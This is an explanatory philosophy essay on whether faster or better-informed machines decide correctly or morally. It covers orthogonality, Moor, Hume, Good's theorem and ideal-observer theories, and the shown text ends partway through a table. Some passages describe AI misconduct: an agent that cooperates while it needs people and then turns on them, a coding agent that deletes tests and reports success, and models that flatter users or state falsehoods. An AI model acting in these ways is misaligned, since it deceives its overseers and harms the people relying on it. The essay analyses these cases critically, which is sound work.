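# Does Deciding Faster or Knowing More Make a Machine's Decisions Correct or Moral?

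## What "fast", "knowledgeable", "correct" and "moral" mean when said of a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions in place of people, or to produce a score or ranking that a person then acts on. Banks use it to approve loans, hospitals to choose which scan a radiologist reads first, and public agencies to select benefit claims to investigate. Some of these systems are simple formulas, while others are machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Machine-learning models now include large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject.

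Such systems are fast, and many of them draw on more information than any person could hold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the future of machine intelligence, note that a language model can already take in several books in seconds. Facts like this one feed an argument about who should be deciding: the machine decides faster and knows more, therefore its decisions are better and it should make them. The doubt about that argument is older than language models. The philosopher James Moor published a paper in 1979 under the title *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*

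Much depends on what "faster", "knows more" and "better" mean, since each word covers several things that vary separately.

### Three kinds of capability, and scale

A system's capability is how well it achieves its objective, which is whatever its builders actually specified or trained it to achieve. Someone who calls a machine more capable than a person may be referring to its speed, breadth of knowledge or quality of reasoning.

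The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform people in nearly every field. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system in many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

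A machine's speed is easy to measure, but its importance can easily be overrated. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 cycles a second, against about two billion for a modern microprocessor, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Trazzi and Yampolskiy add that clock speed alone does not determine how well a processor performs, and that the brain does far more in parallel. A pure speed superintelligence would reach the same conclusions as a person, mistakes included, only sooner. A faster system can reason better if it uses the saved time to go over the problem again, and Bostrom thinks that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. But what a system might become does not establish how well it reasons now.

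Bostrom doesn't list breadth of knowledge as a separate form of superintelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy treat it as part of quality, suggesting that a machine with an offline copy of Wikipedia would be qualitatively superintelligent in the sense of having direct access to all human knowledge. This seems wrong, or at least unhelpful, because a person with an encyclopedia on the desk has much the same access and can still reason badly from it. Genewein and colleagues make a tidier distinction by listing memory and processing speed as separate advantages of digital systems.

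The collective form is the easiest to confuse with scale. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. In another of its examples, a person searching the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Adding minds helps most when they can divide the task, but they also have to spend effort communicating, which is partly why companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them.

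Scale is the number of decisions that one system makes, or of people it affects, under the same rule or model. A system can have large scale and almost no capability. For example, a points formula on a photocopied sheet can govern the waiting lists of a whole country. Digital systems are easy to scale because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, anyone with the hardware can copy them perfectly, including their memory. Copying a system lets it make more decisions but doesn't make those decisions better.

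All these kinds of capability concern how well a system does something and leave open what it does. Genewein and colleagues give their notion of intelligence some formal grounding with a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks. Each task pairs an environment with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens there. The average gives more weight to simpler tasks, regardless of their moral worth. Skill at filling hospital beds with the sickest patients would therefore count the same as skill at filling them with the richest, if the two tasks were equally simple to specify. The definition alone does not prove Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the further claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

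### Six questions about a machine's decision

Praise for a decision is just as ambiguous. It may mean only that the decision is correct by its objective, meaning that no other option would have served the specified objective better. A decision can be correct in this sense even when the objective is bad. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) mentions the spam zombie, a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of junk mail. A zombie that reaches every address on its list has done what its objective requires. A more common problem is that the users' purpose is vague or hard to write down, so the builders replace it with a proxy, a quantity they can measure. A decision can then be correct by its objective but defeat the users' purpose.

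The morally right decision is the one somebody ought to make, taking every moral consideration into account. People disagree about what those considerations are, and in particular about whether anything besides the consequences matters. Two observers can therefore agree completely about how well a system meets its objective and still disagree about whether it acted rightly.

A machine's decisions can also be judged by how it reached them. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities on a paper in *Nature* about this. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news service, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually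 wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A program that condemned the right lies because of how they happened to be worded would perform well but lack competence, and nobody could rely on it once the wording changed. The definition of moral competence is not quite settled. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which sounds more like performance, although the tests it proposes look at whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case and weighs them.

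Competence in this sense does not make the machine a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of blame sets aside the sense in which a hurricane is to blame for destroying a harbour. In that sense, the hurricane caused the damage, but there is nobody to reproach. Some writers include agency in their definition of competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a strong sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. With the narrower definition, one can ask whether a system responds to the right considerations without first settling whether anyone could blame it.

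Moral status, by contrast, concerns how we should treat the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. An animal has moral status, for example, if there is a moral reason to spare it pain for its own sake, regardless of any good its suffering might do for others. A Cambridge University Press text on *moral status* ties it to interests, so paintings and cars lack it because nothing can go well or badly for them. Moral status does not require agency, since most people grant newborns the highest moral status though nobody holds them responsible for anything.

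The sixth question is about authority to decide, the right to make a decision that binds or affects other people. Moor gives an example of how this authority is separate from skill. A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would probably still prefer, justifiably, to choose for herself. He adds that we usually do not let other humans make our ethical decisions either, so the point is not a prejudice against machines.

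The phrase "moral standing" causes confusion here because writers use it with two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives it as another name for moral status. In the literature on blame, it refers to an entitlement. *Manipulation Arguments and the Standing to Blame* describes the idea that one person may be unable to blame another legitimately even though the other deserves blame. Authority to decide is a similar kind of entitlement. So a critic who objects that a computer "has no moral standing" to refuse someone a loan might mean that we owe the computer nothing, which would be irrelevant, or that it has no right to refuse, which would be a serious complaint.

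### Moor's four grades of ethical agent

In 2006 Moor, who taught at Dartmouth College, proposed a scale that is relevant to some of these questions. He restated it in later papers, and it remains a common starting point in machine ethics.

Ethical-impact agents are the lowest category. Their actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner to be on time for appointments. Implicit ethical agents are the next category up, and they have ethical considerations built into their design. Moor's everyday example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and often limits daily withdrawals, all through fixed responses.

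An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situations, and can reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor describes such an agent as acting from ethics and not merely according to it, which is close to the distinction between competence and performance. In 2009 he could find examples only in fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. The nearest everyday candidate now is probably a chatbot that someone asks whether to report a friend's fraud, though, according to UAB Reporter, May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence. A full ethical agent also has features we usually attribute to ourselves, such as consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts about something) and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human, and no everyday machine belongs in this grade.

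Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. The objection is persuasive about the watch, but the grades still describe how ethics enters into what a machine does. A more capable machine does not necessarily get a higher grade. A chess program that beats every human player processes no ethical information, so it would get the same grade as the watch.

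### One ranking and six answers

Suppose a city has 300 subsidised flats and 9,000 applicants. The council wants to house the people who would benefit most from a secure home. That benefit is hard to measure, so the system's builders choose a proxy and train the system to predict which applicants will still be paying their rent after two years. The system ranks all 9,000 in under a minute. It gives 7,000th place to a woman who is fleeing a violent partner and has never rented in her own name.

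| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is her place correct by the system's objective? | Yes | Applicants with her record do lose their tenancies more often than those above her |
| Is it morally right? | No, on most views | It leaves someone in danger without a home |
| Did the system reach it with moral competence? | No | Rental records fixed her place, and her danger played no part |
| Is the system a moral agent? | No | She can blame the council for its choice of proxy, but not the program |
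| Does the system have moral status? | Almost certainly not | Nothing suggests that a ranking program has interests |
| Does it have authority to decide? | In law, yes | The council voted, within its powers, to make the ranking binding |

The answers can change one at a time. A man with a serious illness and three children ranks 40th, where he ought to be, because he has paid rent at one address for ten years. His place is morally right, but the system showed no more competence in his case than in hers. If the builders retrained the system on urgency of need, its rankings might become both correct and morally right. But if a contractor had switched on that better system without asking the council, it would have no authority to allocate flats. A distant successor that could suffer would have moral status, though perhaps it would not rank anybody more wisely.

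### The argument in dispute

One argument is that a machine decides faster and knows more, so its decisions are better and it should make them. The premises cover speed and knowledge but not the quality of the machine's reasoning. "Better" may mean more often correct by the machine's objective or morally better, and getting from the first to the second requires a good objective. Saying that the machine should make the decisions adds a claim about authority. These gaps don't refute the argument, since someone might fill each of them.

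Moor comes close to doing so for one case, the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. He writes that the human response was dangerously incompetent. Because computers are very good at tracking large amounts of information and could instantly direct aid outlets to the people in most urgent need, he argues, a robotic decision-maker might carry out triage more competently and fairly than people did. Speed itself matters morally here, because help that comes too late is useless. Yet Moor's conclusion rests on more than speed and knowledge. He assumes a system that is ethically competent in this limited field, compares it with people who were failing, and treats whether it is appropriate to hand over the decision as a separate question.

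People respond to the general argument in five ways. The first is that capability serves whatever purpose people give it, good or bad, and so does not make a decision moral or immoral. The second is that more knowledge and better reasoning lead to better morals, so a sufficiently capable machine would tend to judge well. The third is that we should judge decisions by their results, and that machines often get better results than people. The fourth, many of whose supporters follow Aristotle, is that moral judgement is more than calculation and takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and to aim at good ends. The fifth is that a decision over other people, however good it is, needs someone who has the authority to make it and can answer for it afterwards.

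## The view that capability serves whatever purpose it is given

On the first of these views, a system that decides faster and knows more gets better at achieving its objective and at nothing else. Capability is morally neutral, so it helps good and bad purposes alike. Someone can hold this view without thinking that machines are neutral, because every system in use has an objective, and people can condemn that objective or whoever chose it. The view concerns what happens when a system gets better at achieving the same objective.

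### Cleverness and the passions

In *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes *deinotes*, or cleverness, as the ability to find and carry out the means to any end that someone proposes. This ability is praiseworthy when the end is noble and villainous when the end is bad, which is why we call both good and bad people clever.

Aristotle separates cleverness from practical wisdom, which the English translation calls prudence. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and moral virtue, because virtue makes the end right and practical wisdom finds the way to it. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is good, and Aristotle thinks vice distorts people's view of that premise. He therefore concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

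He therefore only partly supports the neutral view. He agrees that cleverness serves any end, but he also recognises a kind of practical intelligence that does not. Anyone who cites him in support has to add that machines are gaining cleverness rather than this practical intelligence. That is easy to accept for speed and memory, since a villain who thinks faster or remembers more is still a villain, but it is less obvious for the quality of reasoning.

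David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason never sets our ends. In the section "Of the influencing motives of the will", he gives the example of a merchant adding up his accounts with another person. The merchant uses arithmetic to find the total, but he does the sum only because he wants to pay what he owes. We learn by reasoning what causes what, but if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, learning how they are connected will not move us to act. Hume concludes that reason is the "slave of the passions". By passions he means desires and aversions of every kind, including calm ones such as kindness to children, which he thinks people often mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance.

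Hume's second argument is about truth. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. Anger and thirst represent nothing, so they cannot be false, and reason has nothing in them to correct. Hume allows that a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Without one of these errors, he thinks, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is making no mistake of reason.

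Hume accepts that knowledge changes what people want. If I want a fruit because I expect it to be delicious, I will stop wanting it once you convince me that it isn't. But I still want something delicious, and that desire explains why the new fact mattered to me. The same happens in many cases where learning seems to improve someone's morals. A housing official who discovers that her ranking leaves people in danger may change it the same day, because she already cared about their safety. An official who did not care could learn the same fact and leave the ranking unchanged.

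In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume extends the argument to morality. He argues that morals move people to act and reason alone does not, so morals do not come from reason. Many philosophers reject the second premise because they think that judging an act to be wrong can by itself give someone a motive to avoid it. Hume answers that it is one thing to know virtue and another "to conform the will to it". Anyone who thinks that right and wrong bind every rational being must show that the connection between knowing and willing holds in every mind. Hume thought that nobody could show this in advance of experience, and machines greatly widen the range of minds the proof would have to cover.

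Hume's discussion closes with a paragraph that Lee reproduces as *An Observation which may be found of some importance*. In it, he asks writers to explain how a statement about what ought to be can follow from statements that are "entirely different from it". Even if a housing system stored every fact about 9,000 applicants, none of those facts, taken alone, would be a statement about who ought to get a flat. Adding more facts of the same kind will not supply a moral premise, though this does not prove that a machine could never hold one.

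### What knowledge and speed change in a decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes the separation between facts and ends precise. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the version that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. An agent chooses between acts without knowing which of several states the world is in. Savage proved that if the agent's preferences between acts meet a few conditions of coherence, two functions can represent them. One is a probability function P, which gives the agent's degree of belief in each state. The other is a utility function U, which gives the desirability of what happens when the agent does a particular act in a particular state. The agent then prefers the act a for which this sum is largest:

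Σₛ P(s | data) × U(a, s)

To evaluate an act a, the agent multiplies the probability of each state s given the data by the utility U of a in that state, then adds up the results. U measures how good the act would be, and the conditions of coherence do not limit which outcomes can be given a high U.

More knowledge gives the system more data for this calculation, which changes P. Greater speed lets it find the best act sooner and more times a day. Better reasoning lets it compare more acts and make fewer mistakes in working out the sum. None of these changes U. If an engineer reversed the sign of every value in U, the system would use the same knowledge, speed and skill to find the act it had previously ranked last.

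Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains that even an agent clever enough to examine U would usually have a reason not to revise it, because it has to judge the revision by the goals it has now. If it wants paperclips, it can predict that there will be fewer of them once it stops wanting them. Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent might adopt honesty as a final goal, something it values for its own sake, because others will then trust it enough to make deals. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. In these cases the agent's existing goals supply the reason for the change, so intelligence alone would not lead an agent without such goals to make it.

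The formula also explains why information is valuable, and to whom. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on everything she knows about a horse to one based only on its having a champion jockey, when each may be correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility.

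Suppose the bettor can make a free observation before she chooses, with several possible results, numbered k. For each act a, let f(a, k) be the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is k. If she does not look, she must pick one act for all results, so the highest expected utility she can get is maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k). If she looks, she can pick the best act for each result, and her expected utility is Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k). This cannot be smaller, because after looking she can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking. It is larger unless one act is best for every result.

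Torsell finds the same idea in earlier work, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. One of Hosiasson's arguments is about actual as well as expected gains. Over a series of bets, a bettor whose probabilities match how often the events happen will win at least as much with more information as with less.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that making the observation does not affect the events that determine whether the acts succeed. Bostrom mentions another, that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. A guard who learns the combination of a safe becomes worth threatening, and might have been better off not knowing it. In practice, information also takes time and money to acquire. These limits reduce the value of knowledge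 to the agent who has it, but they give no reason to think that knowledge would improve the agent's aims.

Even where Good's theorem holds, the benefit is measured by the agent's own utility function, U, which appears on both sides of the inequality. A burglar who learns for free which houses are empty this week has a higher expected utility than before, as Good proved, while the owners have a lower one. No similar theorem guarantees that a better-informed choice benefits everyone else it affects.

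### One prediction and two users

Suppose a model predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent next year. A landlord uses it on his 1,000 tenants, and a charity in another town uses it on 1,000 tenants there. In each group, 200 will fall behind unless somebody steps in. The model is 80% accurate, both for tenants who will fall behind and for those who will not, so in each group it correctly flags 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 160 of the other 800.

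The landlord refuses to renew flagged tenants' leases. A tenant who falls behind on rent costs him £3,000, and replacing a tenant with a reliable one costs £1,000. Each refusal therefore saves him £2,000 if the tenant would have fallen behind and costs him £1,000 if not. The charity sends each flagged tenant a £1,000 grant, which is enough to prevent arrears. It values preventing arrears at £3,000, so a grant produces a net benefit of £2,000 if the tenant needed it and wastes £1,000 if not.

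Without the model, either user would have to assume that any given tenant has a 20% chance of falling behind. The expected value of acting would be 0.2 × £3,000 − £1,000, a loss of £400 per tenant, so both would do best to leave everyone alone. Of the 320 tenants the 80% model flags, 160 will fall behind, so a flagged tenant has a 50% chance of falling behind and the expected value of acting is £500. If better data raise the model's accuracy to 95%, it flags 190 of the 200 tenants who will fall behind and only 40 of the 800 who won't. A flagged tenant's chance of falling behind rises to about 83%, and the expected value of acting rises to about £1,480.

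| | No model | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged tenants who would fall behind | None | 160 | 190 |
| Flagged tenants who would have paid | None | 160 | 40 |
| Landlord's gain | £0 | £160,000 | £340,000 |
| Charity's gain, as it values the results | £0 | £160,000 | £340,000 |

The two gains are equal only because the example gives both users the same payoffs, but both would gain from the better model under any payoffs that reward correct flags and penalise false ones. Speed also helps both users. If the model can score everyone overnight, the landlord can send refusals sooner and the charity can pay grants before anyone misses a payment.

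The more accurate model helps some of the landlord's tenants and harms others. Under it, 30 more struggling households lose their homes, while 120 reliable tenants who would have lost theirs now stay. Whether his policy has become morally better depends on how much weight one gives each group, which the accuracy figure doesn't determine.

Accuracy has reduced one kind of harm even though the landlord cares little about his tenants, because he also loses money when he turns away a reliable one. If he could profit by replacing any of them, he would refuse every renewal, and a more accurate model would protect nobody. Bostrom makes a similar point about machine looms, which made textile production more efficient but threatened the livelihoods of handloom weavers. The weavers might have understood the technology fully and still had good reason to oppose it.

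Morally neutral capability can therefore still be dangerous. Everitt, Lea and Hutter point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that when two agents with very different levels of intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one typically gets its way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose we did not really intend. If a system is given a proxy for the intended purpose, a more capable system will serve the proxy better, sometimes at the expense of that purpose.

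### The orthogonality thesis

In the tenant example, people supply the purpose and decide what to do with each prediction. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends the neutral view to machines that pursue goals themselves. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any pairing of the two could in principle exist. His example goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi for ever.

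By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

The basic argument for this view is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a version of this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Suppose a machine can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips each action would lead to. It presumably could, since people answer smaller questions of that kind whenever they plan a factory. Someone could then connect those answers to an agent's controls, and the agent would seek paperclips.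 Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to explain what would go wrong.

Bostrom also draws on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without desires. If Hume is right, then even if high intelligence led an agent to believe moral truths, those beliefs alone would not motivate it. But Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he describes ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a highly effective system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

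Bostrom treats irrational desires in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all his thesis requires.

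*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out a large part of the range of combinations that Bostrom describes, because no agent could fully grasp such a truth and ignore it. Bostrom replies that an agent might plan perfectly while lacking whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts. This reply protects the thesis but risks making it trivial. If "intelligence" excludes any understanding that would change an agent's goals, then intelligence does not change them by definition. The reply also leaves open the more interesting question of whether a machine could learn as much as people hope about medicine, law and human life without also gaining that understanding. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related objection, that the word "intelligence" has two meanings in arguments about dangerous machines.

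In *arguing orthogonality published form*, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, defended a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. He argued first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Second, if humans can build machines of human-level intelligence, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. Third, the same range of goals is possible for any superintelligent agent that humans could build, directly or through other machines. The second step is closer to practice than the first, but it is still about what people could build.

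### Possible combinations and likely ones

Bostrom states explicitly that his claim is about logical possibility. He adds in a footnote that this does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis in a similarly modest way, as saying that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

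Bostrom's arguments do not show that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, though the word "orthogonal" encourages this stronger reading because statisticians often use it in that sense. On that reading, knowing that a machine is intelligent would not help us predict what it wants. Since most conceivable goals have no place for human welfare, it can then seem almost certain that an intelligent machine would be hostile or indifferent to us. Bostrom's arguments do not support this conclusion either. Even if an urn contains a ball of every colour, we cannot infer how often someone will draw a red one without knowing how many balls there are of each colour and how people draw them.

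*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which more or less every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak one, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they count only against the strong version. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers which final goals an agent could settle on if its goal changed over time. It could settle on almost any goal if orthogonality holds, but on only one if there is one true morality that every superintelligence would adopt. Between these extremes, there may be a limited number of stable goals, and designers would have to start the machine close enough to a good one. This middle case seems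 to deserve more attention than it has had, since it would give designers some control over the result without letting them choose any goal they liked.

The machines engineers build are not a random sample of possible minds, and this is especially clear for systems that learn from human text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the independence of knowledge and values does not apply to large language models. By learning to imitate human arguments, the models also learn the values implicit in them. When a model suggests a step towards a goal, it chooses one that seems plausible given what people have written, rather than any step that would work. It would therefore never suggest feeding human flesh into a paperclip factory, even though a pure maximiser might treat the flesh as raw material.

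This is a serious objection to treating the paperclip maximiser as a prediction about language models. It doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because what a model tends to do by default doesn't show that other models are impossible. The word "never" is also too strong for the argument. Human text contains frauds and massacres as well as kindness, and a model that can describe what a decent person would do can usually describe what a swindler would do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* adds that the models select answers likely to satisfy their users. Satisfying the user is not always right, particularly when the user wants help to cheat somebody.

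Defenders of the neutral view can accept that language models start with some human values and still ask where those values came from. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* attributes them to the text and the way the model learned from it. Training can change P and U together, so a model may gain knowledge and values at the same time without one having produced the other. A company could further train a model that knows a lot about honest lending by rewarding it whenever it persuades someone to accept a ruinous loan. This training might fail for practical reasons, but if it worked, the model could use all its knowledge of people's hopes and worries to sell more loans.

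Bostrom allowed in 2012 that a digital mind made by copying a human brain in detail might keep the person's motivations, even after engineers made it superintelligent. He also warned that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motivations. A language model imitates people much more loosely than such a copy would, so his warning applies to it at least as strongly.

An agent can also behave well without having good goals. One that wants only to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people while it needs them to run its computers. Bostrom argues that it would turn on them once it expected to calculate more decimals by doing so. Greater capability would make such an agent better at noticing when cooperation no longer served its goal. Observers who had seen it only while it cooperated could easily mistake its behaviour for a sign of good values.

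Chang (2026) defends this view in *Architectural Wisdom*. He separates intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether anyone should pursue it at all. He imagines a coding agent that is told to clean up a software project's files, deletes the tests along with other inconvenient files, and reports success. The example supports his view less clearly than he suggests, because a more capable agent might well have understood that the owner wanted to keep the tests. But this understanding would have saved them only if the agent's objective gave weight to what the owner wanted, and not merely to how tidy the files looked.

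Chang also considers the objection that enough intelligence brings wisdom, since an intelligent agent will think about the long term and about the people its actions affect. He grants that smarter systems do this better on average. He cites the orthogonality thesis in reply, but this does not answer the objection, because anyone who thinks enough intelligence brings wisdom will reject the thesis for that reason. His empirical reply is better. Language models are far more capable than they were three years ago, yet they still flatter their users and state falsehoods with confidence. This is evidence that capability alone does not remove these faults, though they may have become rarer.

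He also accepts that a system trained on human deliberation may pick up patterns of reasoning that look wise. But he worries that nothing guarantees these patterns will carry over to situations unlike those in its training, especially when someone is deliberately trying to break them. A model might give excellent advice about a dying parent because thousands of people have written about that, but reason badly about a case nobody has discussed.

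## The view that more knowledge and better reasoning lead to better morals

Many bad decisions come from ignorance, haste or bias. A magistrate may jail an innocent man because she never saw the evidence that would have cleared him, and an official may turn away a refugee because he believes something false about her country. If most wrongdoing were like this, a machine that knew more and reasoned better would do less of it, and a capable enough one might judge better than anyone alive. Some philosophers have gone further and defined right judgement as the judgement of someone who knows everything relevant. On that definition, learning more brings a judge closer to judging rightly.

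### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth (1952), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, gave the best-known theory of this kind. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which we can loosely call approval. His observer has six properties:

- It knows every non-moral fact (omniscience).
- It can picture all these facts vividly and at once, including how events feel to the people involved (omnipercipience).
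- It has no special interest in any particular person or group, including itself (disinterestedness).
- It feels no emotion, such as jealousy or devotion, towards particular people (dispassionateness).
- It reacts to the same act in the same way every time (consistency).
- In all other respects it is like a normal human being (normality).

The ideal observer's omniscience covers only non-moral facts because the theory would otherwise be circular, according to an online summary from EPFL, a Swiss university. The observer would approve of an act because it knew the act was right, and the act would be right because the observer approved. The philosopher Jason Kawall adds that, on these theories, ideal observers make an act right by approving of it, rather than just recognizing that it was already right.

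Greater capability gives a machine only some of the traits on Firth's list. More knowledge brings it closer to omniscience, and a large, fast memory helps it consider many facts together. A program may also seem disinterested because it has no family or money of its own. But a model that a landlord trains to protect his income serves one particular person, so it fails Firth's test of disinterest even if it feels nothing.

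Normality is easy to overlook but important. An observer with the other five properties but nothing else of human nature would know that the woman in 7,000th place on the council's housing list was in danger, could picture her fear exactly, and would favour nobody over her. It might still have no reaction at all. Firth's observer disapproves of her place because a normal person who fully imagined her fear would disapprove, so its knowledge directs a sympathy it already has.

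If two normal people brought up in different cultures would still disagree after learning and imagining everything, there is also no single reaction that "any ideal observer" would have. More knowledge would settle many of their disputes, but Firth's theory requires it to settle all of them.

### Hare's archangel and the prole

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a similar judge in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, it can immediately survey every option and its consequences, and choose a principle that it would accept no matter whose position it was in. Its opposite is the prole, named after the underclass in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The prole has extreme human weaknesses and cannot think critically about morality, so he relies on intuitions and simple rules picked up from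 other people. Hare thought that we all resemble both, to different degrees and at different times.

On this view, speed is morally useful. People need rules of thumb partly because they lack the time and information to work out what each case requires. A housing officer with 9,000 applicants might give priority to whoever has waited longest, knowing that the rule will sometimes be unfair. A machine that could examine every applicant's circumstances overnight would have less need for such a crude rule.

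Another of Hare's reasons for keeping to rules is that people under pressure tend to twist their reasoning in their own favour. A biased reasoner who thinks faster is still biased, and will find excuses sooner, and perhaps better ones. This is why the archangel has to be impartial as well as quick.

Hare also argued that knowledge could lead to concern for others. Suppose I want to park my car where your bicycle is standing, and you would mildly dislike my moving it. Hare held that if I fully grasp what this would be like for you, I acquire an equally strong preference that the bicycle not be moved if I were in your position. He also held that a moral judgement applies to every similar case, whoever is in it. So I can say that I ought to move the bicycle only if I would accept the same judgement with our positions reversed. To find such a judgement, I have to weigh your preferences as if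 they were mine, which means I should move the bicycle if I want the space more than you mind the move.

The first step of Hare's argument establishes less than it may seem to, because the preference I acquire concerns only what should happen to me if I were you. A torturer can have that preference, knowing exactly how much he would hate to be his victim, and carry on because he isn't. He has to stop only if he wants a judgement that he could accept from both positions. Hare conceded that someone could consistently refuse to make moral judgements at all, and he offered such a person self-interested reasons to take part in morality. His theory therefore needs a willingness to judge impartially, which complete knowledge of other people's suffering does not guarantee.

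### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky used a related idea in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal for designing a very powerful machine. He argued that the machine should work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and act on it. This is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He did not want the programmers to write down their own moral code, since any code they wrote would preserve their mistakes.

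In one of Yudkowsky's examples, there are two boxes, one with a diamond in it. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but it is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extended this reasoning from one missing fact to much larger changes in what people know and how they think. He expected some predictions of what people would then want to be uncertain, and some people's predicted wishes to conflict, so he wanted the machine to act only where the wishes largely agreed.

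A single fact is enough to correct Fred's choice, because he already wants the diamond. The same kind of correction would help a poisoner who had picked up the wrong bottle. Being "more the people we wished we were" might change the poisoner's aim, but only if he wishes he were gentler. If he wishes he were more ruthless, the extrapolation makes him worse. Yudkowsky then has to rely on the poisoner being outnumbered, or hope that people who had grown up together would have fewer wishes of that kind.

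He proposed using a machine's intelligence to predict what humans would want, with the moral content coming from humans. He did not think a machine would acquire good morals simply by becoming intelligent, so his proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which he accepts.

| | Knowledge and speed | What the theory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once | Impartiality, calm, consistency and otherwise normal human responses |
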